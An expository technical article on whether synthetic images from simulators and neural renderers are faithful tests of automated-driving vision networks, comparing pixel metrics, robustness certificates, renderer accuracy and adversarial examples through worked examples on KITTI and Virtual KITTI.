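# Fidelity of Synthetic Images for Testing Neural Networks: Pixels, Features, Outputs and Safety

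## Testing a vision network on synthetic images

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image and computes something about the scene, such as boxes around the cars, the drivable part of the road or a steering angle. Automated vehicles rely on these networks, and developers need to know where the networks fail before the vehicles drive in traffic. Much of the testing uses synthetic images, which come from a generator (a simulator, a neural renderer or a generative model) rather than a camera. The system under test is either the trained network, which is kept fixed, or the larger system that contains it.

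Fidelity is the degree to which a synthetic image can replace the real scene. For testing, the network must behave the same way on the image as it would in the real scene. An image that looks real to any human viewer is useless as a test if the network detects a pedestrian in it whom it would have missed on the road.

### Why engineers test on synthetic images

Road testing alone is too slow to establish that an automated driving system is safe. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note that showing with statistical confidence that a system's fatality rate is comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres. A change to the software can require new evidence. Road testing also exposes other road users to the failures that testers are looking for. Simulated scenes cost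 less, and engineers can repeat them and run many at once.

Some scenes hardly ever occur. Waymo (2026), the driverless-taxi company, has shown generated camera and lidar (laser distance-scanning) recordings of a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it and a reckless driver leaving the road. Waymo describes such events as "almost impossible to capture at scale in reality" in a statement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026).

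A test also needs labels, the correct answers to compare the network's output with, and on photographs a person has to draw them. Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, observe that hand-drawn boxes are usually a little larger than the cars, by margins that vary between annotators, and that people disagree about when a car counts as "largely occluded". A renderer already has the position of every object, so it can compute the labels. Their pipeline renders each moment of a scene four times: once for the picture, once for the depth of every pixel, once for the object each pixel belongs to, and once for each pixel's motion since the previous frame.

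### From scenario to verdict

A test starts from a scenario description, a list of attributes with values. In the example used from here on, a car with automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision threatens, is driving in the rain behind a near car, with another car far ahead. The description lists the near car, the far car and the rain as present. The generator turns this list into an image, the network processes the image, and a program compares the output with the labels and returns a verdict. If the network draws no box around the near car, the brakes would not engage in time, and the verdict is a failure.

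Industrial pipelines have the same structure but use more detailed descriptions. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes generating camera and lidar data from a structured account of the road users and traffic lights, plus text prompts for weather and time of day.

A test on a synthetic image is useful only as a prediction of what the network would do on the real scene. If the network overlooks the near car in both the real and synthetic images of the braking scene, the test has correctly predicted the failure. The prediction can be wrong in two ways. In a missed failure, the network fails on the real image but not on its synthetic counterpart. For example, if the network detects no car in the real photograph but overlooks only the far car in the synthetic image, the test hides the error that causes the crash, which is overlooking the near car. In a false alarm,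 the network fails on the synthetic image but not on the real one, perhaps because the generator draws rain as thick streaks that no camera would record. Lambertenghi and colleagues explain that missed failures create false confidence, while false alarms lead engineers to investigate defects of the simulator.

Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, call a missed failure a "false negative" and a false alarm a "false positive". This differs from the usual meaning in object detection, where a false negative is an overlooked object. They count errors per object, so a single pair of images can contain both kinds. In one of their examples, the real photograph shows six cars near enough to matter. The network misses two of them in the photograph but finds both in the synthetic version, so they count as two missed failures.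 It also finds the left-most car in the photograph but misses it in the synthetic version, which counts as one false alarm.

### Test images and training images

Developers also train networks on synthetic images, but success in training is poor evidence that the images are suitable for testing. A training image only has to improve the network's performance on real roads, and it can do that without looking like a real road. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of domain randomisation, in which developers scramble lighting, textures and object positions during training so that the network learns to ignore them. A test image has to reveal the network's real behaviour, including its faults, and a street with scrambled textures would be weak evidence of what the network does on an ordinary one. Tests also need accurate labels, whereas training can work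 with noisy or weak ones, as Gaidon and colleagues point out.

Testing a network on synthetic images can be misleading when the same generator also made its training images. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports on a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on pictures from the image generator SDXL Turbo. It correctly classified 99.2% of test pictures from that generator but only 10.3% of real photographs, while the same kind of network trained on real photographs reached 73.0% on the real test set. A test on generated pictures alone would have missed this failure. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) gives the same warning and also reports that a classifier trained to separate generated pictures from real ones does so with very high confidence, even though many of the generated ones look photorealistic to people. This matters for tests of any network, because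 a network can pick up differences that a human inspector would miss. Whether a given system under test reacts to them has to be measured.

### The formal setting

Cheng and colleagues put the test into symbols. A scenario description is a set

$$sd = \{(a_1, v_1), \ldots, (a_k, v_k)\}$$

of attributes $a_i$ with values $v_i$, so the braking scene is $\{(\text{near car}, 1), (\text{far car}, 1), (\text{rain}, 1)\}$, with 1 for "present". The generator is a function $g$ that turns the description into an image $x^s = g(sd)$, a list of $d_0$ numbers. It has settings of its own that the description leaves out, such as the virtual camera's parameters, and it may give a different image each time it runs. The network is a function $f$ from images to output vectors, so the test looks at $f(g(sd))$.

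The remaining piece is the real world. $RW(sd)$ is the set of all real images whose attributes match the description. For the braking scene it contains every photograph that a vehicle's camera could take of a near car and a far car in the rain, in any street and with cars of any colour, because the description leaves streets and colours open. The set is infinite and nobody can have it. What people have is a collection of recorded images $X^{cr}$, and the part of it that fits the description,

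$$\widehat{RW}(sd) = X^{cr} \cap RW(sd),$$

stands in for the whole.

This substitution pushes every measured distance in one direction. Let $D$ be a distance between two images, or between the network's responses to them. Then

$$\min_{x \in \widehat{RW}(sd)} D(x^s, x) \;\ge\; \min_{x \in RW(sd)} D(x^s, x),$$

since the nearest image in a subset cannot be nearer than the nearest image in the full set. The measured distance overstates the true minimum. Say the tolerance is 0.10. A measured distance of 0.08 settles the matter, because the true one is at most that. A measured distance of 0.14 leaves it open: the generator may be poor, or a photograph at distance 0.06 may exist that nobody happened to take. Cheng and colleagues welcome the bias as an error on the side of caution.

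Taking the minimum over a collection of real photographs is cautious only when there are photographs in it. For a tornado the collection is probably empty, and scenes like this are why people wanted a generator. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that practical use depends on assuming that findings about a generator on scenes with real counterparts also hold for scenes without them. They left testing this assumption to later work.

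The definitions are also lenient because they only require the synthetic image to match *some* member of $RW(sd)$. With a description as short as the one above, the network may fail on some of the matching photographs and succeed on others, and a synthetic image qualifies even if it agrees only with one the network handles correctly. In practice, researchers mostly work with matched pairs, in which each synthetic image is compared with a specific real image of the same scene, taken from the same viewpoint where possible.

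### Four things one can require of the image

The same paper is the origin of the four-level scheme that later work on fidelity builds on. Applied to the braking scene, the levels come to this:

- Input-level fidelity requires the synthetic image to lie within a set distance, in pixels or by a perceptual score, of some real photograph of a near car and a far car in the rain.
- Feature-level fidelity requires the activations inside the network to be close for the two images.
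- Output-level fidelity requires the network's predictions to be close, and the far car counts as much as the near one.
- Safety-level fidelity requires only that the network either detects the near car in both images or overlooks it in both, because a mistake about the far car endangers nobody.

Cheng and colleagues presented the scheme at a 2024 IEEE conference on intelligent transportation systems, naming its four types input-value, latent-feature, output-value and safety-aware fidelity. Safaei and colleagues later added a narrower feature-level requirement, decisive-feature fidelity, which requires the image evidence that drives the output to be the same in the real and synthetic images. All of these concern one image at a time. Cheng and colleagues leave aside whether a whole set of synthetic images has the right mix of scenes and whether a simulated drive unfolds as a real one would.

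### KITTI and its synthetic clone

Much of the evidence on these requirements comes from KITTI, a collection of driving data described in *Vision meets Robotics*. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues recorded it in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, from a single Volkswagen station wagon with four cameras, a laser scanner and a satellite positioning unit. The published raw recordings date from five days in September and October 2011, all in daytime. Annotators marked the cars, pedestrians and other road users with three-dimensional boxes, and the benchmark paper, *Are We Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, reports more than 200,000 such annotations. Geiger and colleagues list night, fog and rain among the conditions they hoped to record later. $\widehat{RW}(sd)$ drawn from KITTI is therefore empty or nearly empty for the braking scene.

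Virtual KITTI is a reconstruction of five KITTI videos in the game engine Unity. Gaidon and colleagues placed the cars and the virtual camera using KITTI's own position measurements, so the camera follows the real path. They added side roads, trees and buildings by hand, and positioned the sun by comparing shadows. A real frame and its synthetic clone therefore match closely in the cars and viewpoint but only roughly in the background. The clones have no pedestrians, which are harder to animate. *Virtual KITTI 2* (Cabon, Murray and Humenberger, 2020) re-rendered the five worlds with better lighting and materials and added a second camera, without changing the geometry or trajectories.

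Both versions also include altered conditions, such as rain. Cabon and colleagues ran the same tracking algorithm, which follows cars from frame to frame, on both. Rain lowered its accuracy score by 29.8 percentage points in the older version and by 16.5 in the newer one. They reasonably caution that the two versions implement the weather too differently for an easy comparison. This illustrates a general difficulty with synthetic tests. Both conditions are described as "rain", but their measured effects differ widely, and without a rainy KITTI recording of these streets, we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

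The plain clones allow a more reliable comparison because every frame has a real counterpart. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) formed 2,126 pairs by matching scene, camera and frame number between KITTI and the clone in Virtual KITTI 2. Matching frames this way does not guarantee that their pixels correspond. Only 950 of the pairs have the same image dimensions, and the researchers drew the 96 pairs of their main benchmark from those.

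Another way to get pairs is to start from the photograph. Cheng and colleagues picked 90 KITTI images and had image-to-image models redraw them, which keeps the cars roughly where they were. When they instead had a chatbot describe the photographs and gave the descriptions to the image generator DALL-E 3, they could not precisely control how many vehicles appeared or where. They also had to label the results by hand, because not every generator produces labels automatically as a game engine does.

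The synthetic images in Virtual KITTI 2 also worked much better for testing than for training. When Cabon and colleagues trained a car detector on the five clones and tested it on seven other real videos, the tracking score was 71.5%, compared with 83.9% after training on the five real originals. With a detector trained on real images, the average score was 91.5% on the real originals and 91.2% on the clones. However, they searched for tracker settings separately for each pair of videos, following the method of Gaidon and colleagues, which favors settings that make the two scores agree. The close scores therefore show that such settings exist, which is a weaker result than agreement under settings chosen in advance. The system also made different errors on the clones, with fewer spurious detections and more missed cars.

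## Input-level fidelity, and why a close pixel match does not guarantee the same output

Input-level fidelity compares the two images and leaves the network out. The definition by Cheng and colleagues needs a distance $D_{in}$ between images and a tolerance $\varepsilon_{in}$. A synthetic image $x^s$ generated from the description $sd$ has input-level fidelity if

$$\exists\, \tilde{x} \in RW(sd): \quad D_{in}(x^s, \tilde{x}) \le \varepsilon_{in}.$$

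For a matched pair, $\tilde{x}$ is the paired photograph.

This formula does not include the network $f$, so an engineer could measure a generator once and use the result for every network tested with it. However, two images can be interchangeable for one network and not for another, and a measurement made without the network cannot detect this difference. The user also chooses the distance and the tolerance, so a claim of "high fidelity" at this level means little unless it specifies both.

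### What the common measures compute

Take pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary 8-bit image stores each value in steps of 1/255, and one such step is a grey level, in a colour channel too. Let $e = x^s - \tilde{x}$ be the difference between the synthetic and the real image, a list of $d$ errors. The mean absolute error is the average size of these errors:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} |e_i|.$$

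The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the average of the squared errors and puts it on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB):

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} e_i^2, \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}} = -20\log_{10}\sqrt{\text{MSE}}.$$

Higher is closer. Halving every error adds 6 dB, and dividing every error by ten adds 20 dB.

Both measures depend only on how large the errors are, so they stay the same if the errors move or form a different pattern. Suppose a synthetic image reproduces a KITTI photograph perfectly, except that a distant pedestrian is missing. The pedestrian covered 0.1% of the frame, about 20 by 23 pixels, and the background drawn there differs from the pedestrian by half the full pixel range. The mean squared error is $0.001 \times 0.5^2 = 0.00025$, which gives 36 dB. This is a better score than any driving-scene renderer discussed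 below achieves, but the image can't be used to test whether the network would have overlooked the pedestrian.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images. For a window with means $\mu_x, \mu_y$, variances $\sigma_x^2, \sigma_y^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, it is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)},$$

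where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the image is the average over all windows, and identical images get 1. SSIM rewards edges and textures that rise and fall together, and it penalises a slight overall change of brightness only mildly. Many implementations first convert the images to greyscale, and then the score contains no information about colour. A network that recognises braking cars by their red lights could respond very differently to two images that SSIM rates as nearly identical. Because the index is an average, a missing pedestrian also has little effect on it.

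LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures the distance between two images, so a lower score means a closer match. It passes both images through a fixed network trained to classify photographs and compares the activations at several layers. Its designers fitted the weights of this comparison to people's judgements about which images look alike. LPIPS therefore discounts differences that people tend to overlook, but a driving network may react to some of them. LPIPS belongs at the input level even though it uses activations, because they come from a separate network and don't depend on the system under test.

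The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two collections of images. It computes features for every image with a standard classifier, summarises each collection by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of its features, and returns

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_s \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_s - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_s)^{1/2}\right),$$

with $r$ for real and $s$ for synthetic. FID does not use any pairing. If someone matched every synthetic image with the wrong photograph, the value would not change. It can show that a generator's streets look, on the whole, like real streets, but it cannot establish the fidelity of a single test image, which is what the definition asks for.

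These measures can rank the same images in opposite orders. *Quo Vadis, Driving Scene Reconstruction?* (2026) reports that adding a step to fill in hidden parts of the scene worsened PSNR from 21.76 to 19.92 dB but improved LPIPS from 0.194 to 0.182. An engineer choosing between the two versions would get a different answer from each measure, and neither measure involves the network being tested.

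All four established scores require real images for comparison, and the pairwise ones require a photograph of the same scene. Simulator datasets usually come without such photographs, as Yao, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Autonomous Driving*, so some developers use scores computed from each image alone. Yao and colleagues tried three of these, and Virtual KITTI 2 scored better than the real KITTI photographs on all three. On BRISQUE, where lower is better, the synthetic images scored 19.1 and the real ones 21.6. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the scores measuring how good an image looks, since a rendered image without blur or noise looks very good.

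Yao and colleagues propose a different measure, which compares the statistics of textures and colours across whole datasets. By this measure, held-out KITTI images are 0.102 from the real reference, Virtual KITTI 2 is 0.274 and the older Virtual KITTI is 0.305. The order is plausible, but they trained the measure to separate these same datasets, so its success is weak evidence. Like FID, a measure of style can also miss errors in content, such as the wrong number of cars in an image.

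### When a pixel match does guarantee the same output

Pixel closeness is enough if the network is sufficiently stable around the synthetic image. The local robustness radius $\varepsilon_r$ expresses this stability. It is the largest distance within which no change to the image can move the network's output by more than a set amount $\varepsilon_{out}$:

$$D_{in}(x^s, x') < \varepsilon_r \;\Rightarrow\; D_{out}(f(x^s), f(x')) < \varepsilon_{out} \quad \text{for every image } x'.$$

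Cheng and colleagues connect the radius to fidelity in their Lemma 1. If $x^s$ has input-level fidelity with a tolerance $\varepsilon_{in} < \varepsilon_r$, it also has output-level fidelity with tolerance $\varepsilon_{out}$. The proof takes two lines:

1. By input-level fidelity, there is a real image $\tilde{x} \in RW(sd)$ with $D_{in}(x^s, \tilde{x}) \le \varepsilon_{in} < \varepsilon_r$.
2. By the robustness condition with $x' = \tilde{x}$, it follows that $D_{out}(f(x^s), f(\tilde{x})) < \varepsilon_{out}$.

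The radius must be strictly greater than the distance. The published lemma also allows $\varepsilon_{in} = \varepsilon_r$, but the robustness condition covers only distances below $\varepsilon_r$, so it excludes a real image at exactly that distance. The correction makes no practical difference, because one can always choose a slightly smaller tolerance.

The proven radius and the distance between the synthetic image and the real photograph must use the same measure. A radius proven for squared pixel errors gives no guarantee for an image that is close according to LPIPS. The lemma also guarantees only that the network's outputs for the two images agree, and both may be wrong. If the network misses the near car in the synthetic image and the real photograph lies within the radius, it also misses the near car in the photograph.

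Cheng and colleagues use the lemma to explain the engineers' saying that photo-realistic is not real. A photo-realistic image is close to a real one in its pixels, but the network's outputs for the two images are guaranteed to be close only if the pixel difference is within the robustness radius. The lemma's usefulness therefore depends on how large the radii of real networks are and how close generated images come to photographs.

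### How large the radius is

Robustness researchers mainly use two distances. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest single error in the image, and the $L_2$ distance is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. The root-mean-square error follows from PSNR as $\sqrt{\text{MSE}} = 10^{-\text{PSNR}/20}$, so 30 dB corresponds to 0.032, or about 8/255, and 48 dB to about 1/255. The $L_2$ distance is this error multiplied by $\sqrt{d}$. The $L_\infty$ distance is at least as large as the root-mean-square error, and the two are equal only if every error has the same size. Rendering errors are usually concentrated around edges and moving objects. If all the error in a 30 dB image is in a tenth of its values, the largest error is at least 25/255.

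For most networks nobody can compute the radius exactly. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, describe three ways to prove a lower bound on it, called a certificate:

- Formal verification works out how far the outputs can move for a given range of inputs. The effort grows quickly with the size of the network, and even the main verification competition has included only segmentation networks with less than a million parameters.
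- Randomized smoothing runs the network on many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote. The certificate holds with high probability, and it applies to the vote. A vehicle that runs the network once per frame, without the vote, is not covered.
- Lipschitz networks have a built-in limit $L$ on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. If the best class leads the second-best by a margin $M$, no $L_2$ change smaller than $M/(\sqrt{2}L)$ can alter the decision.

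Massena and colleagues applied the last two methods to 1024 by 1024 pixel images from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs in which the network has to label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. With their Lipschitz network, at least 77.3% of the pixels keep a correct label under any change up to an $L_2$ distance of 0.17. Randomized smoothing on an ordinary network reached 84.8% at the same distance, but it took about a minute per image, while the Lipschitz network took a tenth of a second.

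These percentages are for a very small distance. An image of this size has about 3.1 million values, so an $L_2$ distance of 0.17 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.02 grey levels, or a PSNR of 80 dB. Changing 1,900 of those values by one grey level moves the image outside the certified radius. Rounding an image to 8 bits introduces an $L_2$ error of about 2, roughly twelve times the certified distance.

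Certificates cover larger disturbances when the images are smaller and the task is simpler. On ImageNet, where the network only has to name the main object, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports correct and certified answers for 32.7% of test images at radius 1.5 and 24.8% at radius 2.0, compared with 72.3% correct answers without any disturbance. If these are $L_2$ radii at the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, a distance of 1.5 corresponds to 48 dB.

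For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists the best certified accuracies under the $L_\infty$ distance as 62.7% at a radius of 2/255 and 35.3% at 8/255. The networks certified at 8/255 classify only about half of the undisturbed pictures correctly, against about 80% for those certified at 2/255. Developers also cannot count on randomized smoothing to extend the $L_\infty$ radii much, since *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) attributes their small size to theoretical limits.

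These figures are slightly pessimistic here because certified accuracy counts an image only if the network's answer is correct. The lemma requires only that the answer stays the same, so images with stable but wrong answers would count too. Massena and colleagues define a label-free certificate for this kind of stability.

### How close current renderers come

The renderers whose images come closest to photographs are neural renderers, which fit a three-dimensional model to camera images from a recorded drive and then draw the scene from any viewpoint the tester chooses. Most of the recent ones use Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a cloud of coloured, partly transparent blobs.

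*Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares its own renderer, XSIM, with earlier ones on three driving datasets, and XSIM has the highest PSNR on all three. It reaches 29.1 to 30.8 dB when it redraws images used to build the model, and 27.0 to 29.8 dB on held-out images. In *MCSplat*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) report up to 31.05 dB for redrawn images from Waymo's front camera and 27.64 dB for the next frame, which the model had not received. *Nighttime Autonomous Driving Scene Reconstruction with Physically-Based Gaussian Splatting* (2026) reports similar values for night scenes in the nuScenes dataset, at 29.7 and 27.7 dB.

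The table below converts the certified radii and the rendering errors to one scale. The conversions are approximate because they treat each reported average as if it were the score of a single image.

| Result | Reported value | Root-mean-square error, in grey levels | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, street segmentation (Massena and colleagues) | $L_2$ radius 0.17 | 0.02 | 80 dB |
| Certified, ImageNet | radius 1.5 | 1 | 48 dB |
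| Certified, CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$ radius 2/255 | at most 2 | at least 42 dB |
| Certified, CIFAR-10 | $L_\infty$ radius 8/255 | at most 8 | at least 30 dB |
| XSIM, held-back Waymo images | 29.8 dB | 8 | 29.8 dB |
| MCSplat, next frame, front camera (Wang and colleagues) | 27.6 dB | 11 | 27.6 dB |

On street scenes, the only task in the table that resembles driving, the gap is about 50 dB, which means the rendering errors are more than 300 times larger than the certificate allows. Only the 8/255 certificate is close to what renderers achieve, and it applies to thumbnails and to networks that are wrong about half the time. Even for that certificate, a score of 30 dB would suffice only if every value in the image were off by the same amount. Current renderers and certificates therefore do not satisfy the premise of the lemma.

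Reported PSNR values can also overstate how closely test images match real ones. NVIDIA's *Instant NuRec* (2026), which builds a scene in about 1.5 seconds, scores 28.26 dB over the whole Waymo image but only 24.93 dB on vehicles and other movable objects. The mean squared error on these objects, which matter most for avoiding a collision, is about twice that of the whole image. The scores are also for images of 240 by 160 pixels, while Waymo's front camera records at 1920 by 1280. Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, so errors in fine detail partly cancel before PSNR is calculated.

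The held-back images also come from the same drive as the images used to build the model, and lie very close to them. If a simulated car brakes later or changes lanes, the street must be rendered from places where no camera was, so there is no photograph with which to compute a PSNR. *Unified Sensor Simulation* therefore illustrates a sideways shift of three metres with pictures alone. Good scores on the recorded path are limited evidence about such views, because errors in the geometry turn into errors in the image when the camera moves. Wang and colleagues compared two versions of their renderer and found that the one with the lower score, 30.53 dB against 30.76 dB, reproduced the orientation of surfaces much better. By their measure, 17.4% of its pixels had a surface direction within 30 degrees of the reference, compared with 4.1% for the other version.

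### Outside the radius, the direction of the error decides

A synthetic image outside the radius may still give the same output as the photograph, but the lemma can't be used to predict whether it will. The radius describes the worst case, so one harmful change of a given size is enough to limit the radius to that size. For example, rounding to 8 bits moves an image beyond the certified distance on Cityscapes, but nobody expects it to alter what a network detects.

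A very simple network shows what the outcome depends on. Let it take an image with $224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528$ values and compute a weighted sum,

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{150{,}528} w_i x_i, \qquad |w_i| = 0.001,$$

with some weights positive and some negative. It reports a car if the score is above a threshold. In the braking scene, suppose the near car scores 0.3 above the threshold in the real photograph.

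Now let the synthetic image differ from the photograph by one grey level, 1/255, in every value. If each error has the same sign as its weight, all the contributions add up, and the score shifts by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.59.$$

If each error has the opposite sign, the score falls by 0.59 and the network no longer reports the car. If the signs are random, most contributions cancel. The typical shift is then

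$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 0.0015,$$

which is harmless. Both synthetic images have a PSNR of 48 dB and the same mean absolute error, and a person would probably see no difference between either of them and the photograph. Yet the effects on the score differ by a factor of 388, the square root of the number of inputs.

In general, the score shifts by $w \cdot e = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the errors and the weights. PSNR determines $\lVert e\rVert$ but not $\theta$. The synthetic image would need a PSNR above 54 dB to guarantee that the car's score stays above the threshold. But if the errors are random, even a 30 dB image typically shifts the score by only 0.012, far less than the margin of 0.3.

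### Adversarial examples

Errors that line up with the network's weights are easy to produce deliberately. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2014), Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make a well-trained classifier give a wrong answer by changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice. They used optimisation to search for a small alteration that produced a chosen wrong label, and called the resulting images adversarial examples. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained these images with the arithmetic above, in which many tiny changes, each in the direction that the network's local slope makes harmful, add up to a large change in the output. In their best-known case, a change about the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image made the classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

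An adversarial example has input-level fidelity to the original photograph at a very strict tolerance, yet the network gives a different output. Cheng and colleagues conclude from this that, in synthetic tests, no PSNR short of a perfect match can guarantee the same output from every network, so any guarantee must also include a statement about the network's robustness.

More than a decade of work on defences has reduced the problem but not removed it. Researchers commonly test CIFAR-10 networks against changes of up to 8/255, but such tests can overstate robustness. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein attacked more than 50 defended networks with a standard set of stronger methods and found that the published robustness was in most cases too high by over ten percentage points.

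A certificate gives only a lower bound on the radius, so the true radius could be far larger and the comparison with renderers might be too pessimistic. A successful attack also gives an upper bound. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* reports that the network BRONet-L correctly classifies 81.6% of undisturbed CIFAR-10 pictures, 68.8% under attacks of up to 2/255 and 21.0% under attacks of up to 8/255. For about 61% of the pictures, an attack within 8/255 therefore turns a correct answer into a wrong one, and the true radius is smaller than 8/255. BRONet-L was designed for the $L_2$ distance, so other networks do better at 8/255, but it was still designed to be robust, unlike most driving networks.

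### Simulator errors are not adversarial, but they are not random either

Adversarial examples prove that a close pixel match does not guarantee the same output, but they don't show how often an ordinary simulator's errors change the output. Finding an adversarial example requires a search through the space of images, usually with access to the network's internals, and a rendering program does no such search. The linear scorer partly supports the view that ordinary rendering errors are less harmful. If those errors were independent from pixel to pixel, they would nearly always cancel, and 30 dB would be more than enough.

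Rendering errors are far from independent, though. A generator that draws car paint too smoothly makes the same mistake on every car, at thousands of neighbouring pixels. If every error in the linear scorer has the size that corresponds to 30 dB, the score does not change when 50% of the errors push it down. When 53% do, the score falls by 0.3 and the scorer misses the near car. At 48 dB, it would take 75%. A closer pixel match therefore reduces the risk, but at the error levels of current renderers a slight bias is enough to change the output. Real networks are not linear and their weights differ in size, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for a real detector.

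A generator's bias does not average out over a large test, because the same generator draws all the images. If it draws cars too smoothly, for example, the network's output can shift in the same direction across a test of ten thousand scenes.

Test procedures can also involve a search for failures. Random scenes reveal few of them, so engineers often let a program vary the weather, the lighting and the positions of the cars until the network fails. The program keeps the scenes with the worst results, whatever the cause. If a low sun and a wet road together produce a rendering error that makes the network fail, the search will tend to find that combination. The program controls much less than an attacker who can set every pixel, but it also optimises towards failure, and some of the failures it finds will be false alarms caused by rendering errors.

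### Errors from the camera

Many shared errors come from leaving out the camera. A renderer computes the light arriving at each pixel, whereas a photograph has gone through a chain of physical and digital steps, each of which leaves a pattern:

- Sensor noise varies with the brightness and is strongest, relative to the signal, in dark parts of the image. A rendered night scene without noise is cleaner than anything a camera records.
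- Most sensors measure one colour per pixel, through a mosaic of red, green and blue filters. The camera fills in the two missing colours from the neighbours, a step called demosaicing, which produces coloured fringes at sharp edges. A renderer computes all three colours directly.
- JPEG compression divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discards fine detail in each, which leaves faint edges between blocks.
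- Networks usually take images of a fixed size. Programs that shrink an image without smoothing it first turn fine textures into false coarse ones, so two programs can produce different inputs from the same file.

Reconstructions of driving scenes show how much such steps change the pixels. The cameras on one car differ in exposure and colour processing, so Wang and colleagues give their renderer a separate stage that reproduces each camera's look. Adding this stage raised PSNR from 29.35 to 30.53 dB without changing the three-dimensional scene. Many cameras also expose the image row by row, which distorts it when the car is moving. In *Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, switching off the simulation of this effect lowered XSIM's PSNR on new views from 30.03 to 28.95 dB. *Instant NuRec* computes a colour correction for each camera, and the tester can choose whether the simulator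 applies it, so the network may receive different images of the same street.

Detectors react to changes of this type even when no adversary has designed them. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), Michaelis and colleagues damaged test images with sensor noise, blur, JPEG compression and other distortions. The performance of standard detectors dropped to between 30% and 60% of its original level. Much of the damage was plainly visible, and therefore larger than the errors of a good renderer, so the experiment does not show how detectors respond at 30 dB or above.

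Cheng and colleagues compared what detectors found in 90 KITTI photographs with what they found in synthetic versions of the same scenes. They applied simple filters that changed the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the synthetic images by up to 20% in either direction, without moving, adding or removing any cars. On one of the synthetic datasets, the detector SSD300 found 105 nearby cars in only one image of a pair with the best of the 125 filter settings, and 130 with the worst. These numbers exaggerate the effect of a typical filter because they are the extremes of many trials on a small sample. The best setting also differed for each of the three detectors, although the synthetic images were the same. A measure that leaves out the network would have given the same best setting for all three.

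## Why a close pixel match is not required

A synthetic image can differ from the photograph in almost every pixel and still be a faithful test. The argument for this is short:

1. The network gives the same output for many different images.
2. A test needs only the network's output, or its error, to recur.
3. So an image far from the photograph in pixels can be a faithful test.

For example, a crude rendering of the braking scene, with flat grey buildings and the wrong paint, is good enough if the network fails to detect the near car in both the rendering and the photograph.

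Many images share an output when the output is small. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, while a steering angle is a single number. This would not hold for a network whose output is as detailed as its input, such as one that removes noise from photographs, because most pixel errors in the input would reappear in the output. Segmentation networks fall in between because they label every pixel, so moving a car in the image changes the output, but changing the car's color might not.

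Reproducing the network's real-world output is not enough when engineers want to know more than whether it fails on one scene. After finding a failure, they often move the car a little closer or make the rain heavier to see where the failure stops. The network must then react to each change as it would on the road, and a matching output for the original scene does not guarantee that.

Even if both premises hold, they show only that such an image *can* be a faithful test. A particular generator's images could still be useless, so an engineer has to measure whether they work.

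### Errors that cancel

The linear scorer of the previous section, which reports a car if a weighted sum of the pixel values is above a threshold, gives an exact example. Let half of its weights be +0.001 and the other half −0.001. The synthetic image is badly overexposed, so that every value is 0.3 higher than in the photograph, on the scale from 0 to 1. (The photograph is dim, with no value above 0.7, so the brighter values still fit on the scale.) The positive weights then add $75{,}264 \times 0.001 \times 0.3 \approx 22.6$ to the score, and the negative weights subtract the same amount:

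$$s(x^s) - s(\tilde{x}) = 0.3\sum_{i=1}^{150{,}528} w_i = 0.$$

The PSNR is $-20\log_{10} 0.3 \approx 10.5$ dB, and the difference is easy to see, but the scorer still detects the near car with the same margin, 0.3 above the threshold. It missed the car in the 48 dB image, whose errors all opposed the weights, so an engineer who chose between the two images by PSNR would pick the wrong one.

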